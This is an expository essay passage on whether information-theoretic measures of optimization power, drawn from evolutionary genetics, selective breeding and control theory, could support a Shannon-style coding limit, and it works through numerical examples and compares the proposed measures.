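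### Measurements on proteins and RNA

In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about 6 trillion random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, for any that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated kinds. Allowing for losses during the experiment, they estimated that roughly one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP about as well as these do, or 36.5 bits.

In 2004, James Carothers, Szostak and two colleagues measured how the bits grow with performance by comparing eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, one of the building blocks of RNA. They made many mutated copies of each molecule, kept the copies that still bound GTP, and looked for positions where those copies agreed. A position where only one of the four nucleotides works counts as 2 bits. Two positions that can hold any matching pair also count as 2 bits in total, because only 4 of the 16 combinations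 match.

Among the eleven molecules measured, a structure that bound ten times as tightly took about 10 more bits to specify, or five more fixed positions. Such a structure is about a thousand times rarer among random sequences. The molecules covered a nearly thousandfold range of binding strength, so by this rule the tightest binder is about a billion times rarer than the weakest.

Eleven molecules are a small sample, and it was unclear how to score the paired positions, so Carothers and colleagues used three methods. *RNACompress* later replaced these with a single measure based on compressing a description of the molecule's structure, and also found that tighter binders tend to be more complex. Each score also applies to only one structure, while functional information counts every sequence that binds at least as well, whatever its structure. The score is therefore only an upper limit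 on the functional information.

A later experiment largely avoided this problem by testing nearly all of the 2.8 × 10^14 RNA sequences of 24 nucleotides for GTP binding. *Fitness Landscapes of Functional RNAs* (2015) calls the resulting map a milestone, but notes that longer molecules can't be covered fully. The same approach works for gene control. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite experiments that measured the gene activity driven by random promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. One experiment tested 100 million promoters in yeast, enough to measure scores of up to about 26 bits.

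### A proposed law of increasing functional information

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, coauthored by Hazen, proposes as a law of nature that functional information increases in any system where many different configurations undergo selection for some function. The law is meant to cover minerals and stars as well as living things.

Much of this law follows from the definitions. Selection for a function means that better performers persist, and better performance means more functional information. The law could fail if copying errors destroyed function faster than selection restored it, but it gives no rate for either process. Whether functional information increases also depends on which function an observer chooses. When the ancestors of moles moved underground, they gained functional information for digging and lost it for seeing. A more informative law would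 state a limit on how fast selection can add information, and geneticists have worked on such limits since the 1950s.

### The cost of replacing a gene variant

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defines genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic makeup would arise by chance. He also uses the substitutional load, which is the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one.

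*Selection As Noisy Channel*, a tutorial on these results, derives the cost of one replacement, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane first calculated in 1957. Suppose a variant gives its carriers a small advantage s, and a share p of the population has it. Average fitness is then about s(1 − p) below what it would be if everyone had the variant. The variant's share grows by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a cost of 1/p for each unit of growth, so the total cost is

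∫ dp/p, from p₀ to 1 = −ln p₀

where p₀ is the variant's initial share. The advantage s cancels out, because strong selection costs more per generation but takes fewer generations.

Without selection, a variant with an initial share of p₀ has probability p₀ of taking over. Its takeover therefore scores −log2 p₀ bits, which is the cost converted from nats to bits. For a variant that starts in one organism out of 1,000, the cost is 6.9 nats and the score is 9.97 bits. Takeovers in this simple model always reach the limit.

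Kimura estimated that a population can bear a load of 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.199/ln 2 = 0.29 bits per generation. At about one generation per year, this adds up to roughly 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

### A limit of about one bit per generation

Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, counts only information that shows up in an organism's body or behavior. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes them all blue, the species gains one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. The cost is the death of offspring. If each pair of parents has N offspring, the long-term gain is at most about

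log2(N/2) bits per generation

If each pair has N offspring and the population is stable, an average of two survive, so selection can multiply a type's share by at most N/2 per generation. A population without sex or mutation can reach this limit. Suppose 1,024 types are equally common, each pair has four offspring, and the better half always survives. After ten generations, only the best type is left, which is a gain of 10 bits. Worden argues that the limit also holds with sexual reproduction, though he concedes his mathematics was not rigorous.

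His measure has a serious gap because it depends only on how varied a population is. If the average weight in a species rises from 50 to 80 kilograms and the spread stays the same, the species gains no information by this measure.

Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) to estimate how much meaningful DNA a mammal can have. His argument has three steps:

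1. Selection among mammals provides roughly one bit per generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it does so. Every meaningful DNA base therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it from copying errors.
3. The error rate is about 10^−8 per base per generation, so one bit of selection can protect about 10^8 bases. At 2 bits each, these hold 25 megabytes.

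He then wrote a simulation to check the result, but its output didn't match. Another participant, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadruples the amount. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the amount would only double. When a reader removed sexual reproduction from the program, the results matched Yudkowsky's prediction.

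According to a later summary on LessWrong, the error is in the second step. Even if each mutation causes one death, one death can remove many mutations. If all 3 billion bases in the human genome mattered, each child would have about 30 new harmful mutations. If the average person carried 1,400, the standard deviation between people would be about √1,400 ≈ 37. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations would lower the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 30 mutations, enough to balance the new ones. This shows that the argument for 25 megabytes fails, but not that the whole genome is meaningful, because the calculation assumes random mating and perfect selection.

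The estimate also conflicts with genetic data. Yudkowsky explained in the discussion that his bound applies to all bases where a change reduces fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7 percent of the human genome consists of such bases. That is about 210 million bases, twice his limit. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but not the wider view that evolution adds information slowly.

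### What sexual reproduction adds

The physicist David MacKay had already published a theory that explains the simulation, first in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation and the worse half dies. MacKay counts each additional good site as one bit. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, which mixes the parents' genes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

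The difference arises because mutation makes children worse on average than their well-adapted parents. Recombination keeps the average the same while still producing children that differ widely, so selection can raise the average further. In random genomes of G sites, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the worse half of the population raises the average by 0.4√G. With 10^8 sites, the gain is 4,000 good sites in one generation.

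Wei Dai noticed an apparent paradox in this result. Suppose a student has to answer 10,000 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. A friend with the answer key can send her one bit, so he tells her whether most of the answers are "true" or "false". If she gives that answer every time, she gets about 40 more right than she would by guessing, so one bit seems to have become 40.

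The paradox disappears if we measure information as Shannon did. Each of her answers is now right with probability 0.504, and knowing this removes only 10,000 × (1 − h(0.504)) = 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the key, where h is the entropy of a biased coin. MacKay's 4,000 additional good sites among 10^8 also amount to 0.46 bits.

Recombination still exceeds the one-bit limit, but only over several generations. Different survivors carry different good sites, and recombination can bring them together in one genome. If children draw each site at random from the whole breeding population, the number of additional good sites grows in proportion to time. The information grows with the square of time, reaching about 0.46t² bits after t generations, as long as each site is still close to random. After 100 generations, that is 4,600 bits, or an average of 46 per generation.

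In his postscript, Worden rejects MacKay's model because it treats fitness as a sum. He argues that one broken enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions, so fitness is more like a product. This is a good objection for essential parts. But if every factor in a product is close to 1, the product ranks organisms the same way as a sum of logarithms, and many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

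Peck and Waxman show how much interactions between genes can matter. In a standard model they discuss, evolution starts from a random genome and stops when no single change would improve it. If the genome has 5 million sites that act independently, evolution corrects about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about 17 changes.

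In both cases, any further single change would be harmful, so a biologist counting 2 bits per site would get 10 million bits. But with maximal interactions, nearly the whole sequence is still random. About one random genome in 15 million is better than all its single-change neighbors, which corresponds to only 24 bits. The estimates for GTP-binding RNA, which also count conserved positions, could be too high for the same reason.

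### A general bound on accumulation

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound on information for both sexual and asexual populations. They imagine evolution running many times from the same starting point, with and without selection, and define information as the KL divergence of the distribution of outcomes with selection from the distribution without it. Their bound on the information in a population's genetic makeup also limits the information in a single genome and in an organism's traits.

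The cost C is the KL divergence between the parents that selection picks and a random choice from the same population. If only the better half can breed, C is 1 bit. In a population of N organisms,

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The factor N appears because every parent is a separate draw. The proof adds up the costs to get the divergence of the population's whole history, which is at least as large as the divergence of its final state.

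How close a population comes to the bound depends on the strength of selection. Suppose one organism in an asexual population of 100 has a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 percent chance of taking over. If only its carrier may reproduce, it takes over in one generation. This adds log2 100 = 6.64 bits at a selection cost of 6.64, although the bound would allow 664 bits at that cost. Very weak selection gains nearly 100 bits per unit of cost, but adds little information in total. For example, doubling the variant's chance of taking over to 2 percent adds only 0.006 bits. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its cost comes from making the variant spread faster, which doesn't affect the final outcome.

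This explains a conflict with *Selection As Noisy Channel*, which treats random changes in gene frequencies as noise and estimates that selection can transmit about ½ ln(1 + N·V) nats per generation. V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness. For N = 10,000 and V = 0.02, this gives only 3.8 bits, while Hledík's bound for asexual reproduction gives 144. But the formula treats the population as a single channel. If selection acts equally on many independent genes, each is a separate channel with a share of the variance:

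| Genes under selection | Bits per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| No limit | 144 |

The table shows that spreading selection over more genes increases the capacity. The tutorial's conclusion that limited capacity forces most genetic variation to be neutral therefore doesn't follow.

Hledík's bound would allow a sexually reproducing population of 10,000, at a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, to gain up to 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

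They found no general bound on how much information selection can maintain against mutation. In one simulation, a population of 40 with 1,000 sites maintained 88 bits with only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Each site was about twice as likely to be good as bad and contributed about 0.09 bits.

### Breeding as a communication channel

*Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) comes closest to a coding limit for an optimization process. Watkins imagines a geneticist in prison who breeds fruit flies to send a message. After many generations she releases the flies, and a colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The channel's capacity is the largest possible mutual information between her choice of breeding rule and the genome her colleague reads.

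This is essentially the quantity that Wentworth later called bits of optimization, with the breeding rule as the goal and the genome as the outcome. It depends on how the flies reproduce and mutate, so it describes the optimizing process, which the threshold in the data-rate theorem does not.

In Watkins's model, each message is an ideal genome, and the half of the population closest to it breeds. Each site mutates with probability u. If the genome is short enough for selection to keep it free of errors, it can carry at most about 0.69/u bits. With a long genome and thorough recombination, the capacity is about 0.115/u². At u = 0.001, the short genome can carry at most about 693 bits and the long one about 115,000. An asexual population of size N can reach only about log(N)/u, up to a constant factor.

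The capacity is large because the information is spread across many sites, each carrying very little. In a genome of 10 million sites, each would match the ideal only about 56 percent of the time, but together they would carry about 113,000 bits. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested in the discussion of Yudkowsky's argument that such a code could in principle get around the 25-megabyte limit, but he doubted that evolution used one.

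Watkins calculates capacity only for selection rules that favor genomes close to an ideal one. His result shows approximately what breeding can achieve, but it doesn't prove that other rules couldn't transmit more information. Hledík's bound on accumulation covers every form of selection but is often far above what selection achieves, so neither result is a complete coding limit. Hledík and colleagues say it is unclear whether any form of selection could maintain more information than weak selection with recombination at the same cost of selection.

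## The argument that the measures cannot yet support a coding limit

The results on breeding and evolution each give part of a coding limit, but they didn't start from a general measure of optimization power. The case against the general measures is that a coding limit needs four things:

1. a task that people can define without the measure, such as compressing a message
2. a resource on the other side of the inequality, such as binary digits or uses of a channel
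3. a rule for combining independent problems, so that the score for many problems follows from the scores for each one
4. a baseline that belongs to the problem and not to the observer

Each proposed measure lacks at least one of these four properties. If all four are necessary, none of them can support a coding limit in its present form. The argument does not rule out a better measure, and some of its premises are weaker than they look.

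### Tasks and resources

The tail measure applies to any ranking of outcomes, so it isn't tied to a task, and a score of 10 bits doesn't show what is achievable. Garrabrant's measure and the volume ratio have the same problem. Researchers proved the theorems that come closest to coding limits by starting from a task, such as stabilizing a machine, and deriving the number in the proof.

Wentworth's measure is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about a randomly assigned goal. It does have a task, since engineers already train agents to reach whatever goal they are given. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) treats the commanded goal as a message and the state the agent reaches as the received signal. The paper relates this to "goal sensitivity", how much better an agent does at a goal when told to pursue it than when told to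 pursue another.

One of its theorems uses an expression from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If there are N goals and the agent reaches the commanded one with probability x, the mutual information between goal and outcome is at least

H(G) − h(x) − (1 − x) log2(N − 1)

where H(G) is the entropy of the goal and h is the entropy of a biased coin. With eight equally likely goals and a success rate of 90 percent, this is 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits. Good performance on the task therefore guarantees a minimum score.

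None of the proposed measures includes a resource. But the formula for entropy doesn't include binary digits either, and the source coding theorem was needed to connect the two. The second premise is therefore a requirement on the theorem, which a measure can meet if each of its bits corresponds to a fixed amount of some resource.

Two results link a score on the tail measure to the resources needed to reach it. Random search needs 2^b draws on average to reach an outcome that scores b bits, but this only restates the definition. The fixed-target bound is more informative. In any environment, n bits of observation can raise the score by at most n bits above the best blind policy's score.

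### Two problems solved together

Suppose a player plays two separate games, each with eight equally likely outcomes, and gets the second-best outcome in both. Each result scores 2 bits. The score for the pair depends on how the player ranks the 64 possible pairs.

If the player adds the two ranks, counting the best outcome as 1, the total is 4. Six pairs do at least as well: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). The joint score is log2(64/6) = 3.4 bits. If the first game takes priority and the second only breaks ties, ten pairs do at least as well. Eight have the best outcome in the first game, and two have the second-best outcome in the first game and the best or second-best in the second. The joint score is then log2(64/10) = 2.7 bits.

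Other rankings give an even wider range:

| How the player ranks pairs | Pairs at least as good | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| By the worse of the two results | 4 | 4 bits |
| By the sum of the ranks | 6 | 3.4 |
| By the first game, with the second as a tiebreaker | 10 | 2.7 |
| By total utility, if each step up doubles the utility | 16 | 2 |
| By the better of the two results | 28 | 1.2 |

Ranking by the worse result gives the sum of the separate scores in this case, but not in general. For example, a best and a second-best outcome score 3 and 2 bits separately but only 4 bits together.

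No complete ranking makes the scores always add up. The pair (1,1) would have to score 6 bits, so it would have to be alone in first place. The pairs (1,2) and (2,1) would each have to score 5 bits, so exactly two pairs, the pair itself and (1,1), would have to do at least as well. But a complete ranking either ties (1,2) and (2,1) or puts one below the other. In both cases, at least one of them has at least three pairs that do as well or better, because (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) all count.

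The scores do add up if one pair counts as at least as good as another only when it is at least as good in both games. Some pairs, such as (1,3) and (2,2), then can't be compared, because each is better in one game. Altair excludes such rankings in his introductory *Draft* because an observer has to know whether to credit a process for getting above any given state.

Garrabrant's measure isn't additive either. Two independent tasks whose success rates each rise from 50 to 80 percent score a total of 0.64 bits when scored separately, but 0.58 bits when scored together with utility defined as the number of successes.

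### When the task supplies the rule

The third premise is a good objection to a measure that must work for every ranking, but a specific task can supply its own rule. Suppose the player cares about the sum of the ranks over many games and gets the second-best outcome in all of them:

| Games | Sum of separate scores | Joint score | Joint score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
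| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 104.7 | 1.05 |
| No limit | | | 1.01 |

As the number of games grows, the joint score per game converges to a fixed number. By a theorem of Harald Cramér, this number is the smallest KL divergence D(p′‖p) from the baseline p among distributions p′ with an average rank of 2. Swapping the order of the distributions in Garrabrant's measure gives the same number. Shannon's entropy arises similarly, from counting how many very long messages are likely.

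Achieving the number also requires observing bits. For example, suppose a controller faces a long row of dials, each with eight positions, with position 8 the best. Each dial starts in a random position that the controller can't see. The controller chooses how far to turn each dial, and a dial that passes 8 continues from 1. Any policy chosen without information about the starting positions leaves each dial in a random position. A helper sees all the starting positions and can send the controller R bits per dial.

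If every dial must end in one of the two best positions, the controller needs 2 bits per dial. Two bits are also enough, because one of four turns (by 0, 2, 4 or 6 positions) always brings the dial to one of those positions. If only the average rank must be 2, the limit is 1.01 bits per dial.

The converse follows from the fixed-target bound. With n dials and R bits per dial, the helper can send 2^(nR) messages, so its help can multiply the blind chance of success by at most 2^(nR). To show achievability, the helper and the controller agree in advance on a long list of random sequences of turns. Each sequence is as likely to work as a blind attempt. With slightly more than 1.01 bits per dial, the list can be long enough that at least one sequence almost certainly works, and the helper sends the number of that sequence.

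This is a coding limit that meets all four conditions. It is a simple case of Shannon's rate-distortion theory, so it isn't a new theorem about optimization. It also relies on a special symmetry in which every blind policy gives the same distribution of outcomes, so nobody can dispute the baseline. But it shows that the tail measure can appear in a coding limit once a task determines how results combine.

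### Limits for a single use

A different objection to the third premise comes from one-shot information theory, which proves bounds without long sequences. As Liu (2025), in *One-Shot Coding and Applications*, explains, data packets in real systems are never infinitely long and can be very short. One-shot theory therefore considers a single use of an arbitrary channel. One of its bounds, by Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, guarantees that some code for L messages has an error probability of at most

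E[min{((L − 1)/2) × 2^(−i), 1}]

Here i is the information density, log2 of the factor by which the received signal raises the probability of the signal that was sent. For Shannon's blocks of seven digits with at most one error, i is always 4 bits. The bound then guarantees an error rate of at most 3 percent for two messages and 47 percent for sixteen. Hamming's code sends sixteen messages without any errors, so the bound is far from the best possible result for this channel.

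*One-Shot Classical-Quantum Capacity and Hypothesis Testing* (2010) derives limits for a single use of a channel from a statistical test. The test must nearly always accept a sent signal paired with the signal it produced. The score is minus log2 of the probability that the test accepts two unrelated signals. For the seven-digit blocks, the test can accept any two blocks that differ in at most one place. Two unrelated blocks pass with probability 8/128, so the score is again 4 bits.

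Like the tail measure, this score is minus log2 of the baseline probability of a target set. The objection is therefore partly right. A useful bound on optimization could apply to a single problem, and the form of the tail measure does not rule out such a bound.

One-shot theory still needs a rule for combining problems to recover Shannon's limit. Liu treats n uses of a channel as one large use. The information densities of independent uses add, and their average approaches the mutual information. Without this step, the error bound depends on the whole distribution of the information density rather than on a single number.

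### The choice of baseline

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example of how simply counting outcomes can go wrong. If the best outcome in a ranking is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the others are countless ways they could break, anyone with that ranking would get an enormous score for doing nothing. The reader concluded that a measure always needs a prior, and that a measure that seems to lack one has a hidden prior.

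The amount of information in a policy can also depend on the observer's prior. Suppose two unconnected machines each have two states and two actions, and the reward is the sum of a reward for each machine. By the formula that Harwood and colleagues proved, an observer who knows that the machines are unconnected learns 2 bits from the best policy for each, or 4 bits in total. Another observer treats them as one machine with four states and four actions and considers all transition probabilities equally likely. This observer learns 4 × log2 4 = 8 bits from the same policy.

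But channel capacity also depends on a model. It is calculated from the probability of each received signal given each sent signal, so an engineer with the wrong probabilities will calculate the wrong capacity. Information theorists even study channels that neither the sender nor the receiver fully knows, and Liu proves one-shot results for two secrecy problems of this kind.

A wrong model is easier to detect in coding than in measuring optimization. A code designed for a line with 1 percent errors may fail on a line with 5 percent, and two engineers who disagree about the error rate can count the errors, whereas two people who score a tidying robot using different beliefs about the room may never find out who was right.

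People can settle the question by agreeing to use the same room without the robot as the baseline. For a retrained language model, the baseline can be the original model, which anyone with a copy can sample. The fourth condition should therefore require a testable baseline, and the tail measure meets that condition in some settings.

In the same discussion, another participant compared the problem to one in thermodynamics. If entropy reflects an observer's uncertainty, then ice seems to melt because an observer has become less certain about it. Altair replied that an ice cube has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of water, regardless of the observer. He was trying to define objective optimization as a fall in complexity but hadn't finished the mathematics. Such a definition would not require choosing a baseline, but it would also not refer to a goal, so a process that turned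 a city into a uniform crystal would score very well.

### Which conditions the measures and bounds meet

The next table applies the four conditions, with the fourth in its weaker form:

| Measure or bound | Independent task | Resource | Rule for combining | Testable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail measure | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Gain in expected utility | no | no | with a common unit | sometimes |
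| Garrabrant's measure | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Volume ratio | no | no | yes | no |
| Wentworth's bits | yes | no | yes | needs none |
| Touchette–Lloyd theorem | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Its 2026 extension to goals | yes | yes | apart from the correction term | yes |
| Fixed-target bound | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Query bounds for minimization | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data-rate theorem | yes | yes | yes | yes |

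Wentworth's bits add up across independent systems if the agent uses its observations of each system only to act on that system. An agent that observes all the systems in advance can do better, like the writer who knows where all the faulty memory cells are, but Gelfand and Pinsker's formula still gives the limit in such cases.

The table also shows that the four conditions aren't sufficient. The fixed-target bound meets all four, but in many problems no policy reaches it. The data-rate theorem is a full coding limit, but its number is a property of the task, not of the controller.

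That alone needn't disqualify a measure. In Shannon's theory, entropy describes only the source of the messages, and a second number, capacity, describes the channel that carries them. A similar theory of optimization could use the tail score to measure a task's difficulty and Wentworth's bits to measure an agent's capacity.

However, the two numbers can't be compared in the same way. Only the amounts matter in communication because a code can translate any kind of message into signals for any channel, but influence over one part of the world doesn't translate into influence over another. A technician with 10 bits of influence over a set of lights may be unable to open a locked door, a task that might score only 1 bit. A general coding limit for optimization would need a rule for which kinds of influence are interchangeable, and none of the four conditions provides one.

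### Whether to continue the search

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the impossibility proof and presents it as evidence that the analogy with information theory is not fertile. It also suggests that utility functions may already be the right mathematical definition of optimization (its "true name"), since they measure optimization directly, whereas probabilities don't directly measure information.

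This is a reasonable point about success. Expected utility already measures how well an agent has done, whereas the probabilities of letters give the length of a message only after taking logarithms and averaging. But expected utility doesn't measure how much the agent had to observe. In the dial example, the goal is the required average rank, and reaching it requires 1.01 bits of observation per dial.

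Altair prefers an ordering to a utility function. In the discussion, he gave gradient descent and natural selection as examples of optimization that never involves choosing between gambles. His *Draft* describes an ordering as "emphatically not a utility function"; a utility function would be a stronger claim about the process. On this view, the tail measure's insensitivity to utilities is not much of a defect.

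One participant took up this idea and proposed versions of entropy and KL divergence that imitate Shannon's formulas using tail scores, but they lack the uses of the originals. The new entropy of a distribution is the average tail score of a random draw from it. This average is 1.44 bits for every continuous distribution, so it can't be used to distinguish between them. The new divergence is then the average tail score minus 1.44 bits, as in Good's correction.

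Researchers who extend results from control theory are more optimistic. Harwood and colleagues, who include Altair, call the Touchette–Lloyd theorem illuminating but too simple, because it covers only reducing entropy in a single step. Their own theorem covers rewards over many steps, and the 2026 extension of Touchette and Lloyd's result covers chosen goals. Harwood and colleagues hope such results will show what an AI system's performance implies about its knowledge of the world, and so help people judge when to trust it in unfamiliar situations.

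Both results make progress on the first two conditions, since they start from a goal and count information. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to them, because neither is meant to give every action a score that works for all utility functions. But a coding limit would show how much reward an agent can get with half the information, and the theorem about rewards doesn't show this.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success in this field. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the theory of agents, describes the field in its subtitle as "not really math, not really science". It contrasts scientific theories, which gain support by predicting new observations, with mathematical theorems, which only have to follow from their axioms. Critics doubt the field's value because its idealized models have produced few testable predictions about real systems. Dovetail acknowledges on its page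 about optimization that the vocabulary is also unsettled.

Shannon's standard offers a more specific test than either of these. Researchers can choose a task that matters for other reasons, such as earning a reward over many steps, and ask how performance depends on the information available to the agent. If the answer depends on a single number, that number is a useful measure for the task, even if it resembles none of the existing proposals.
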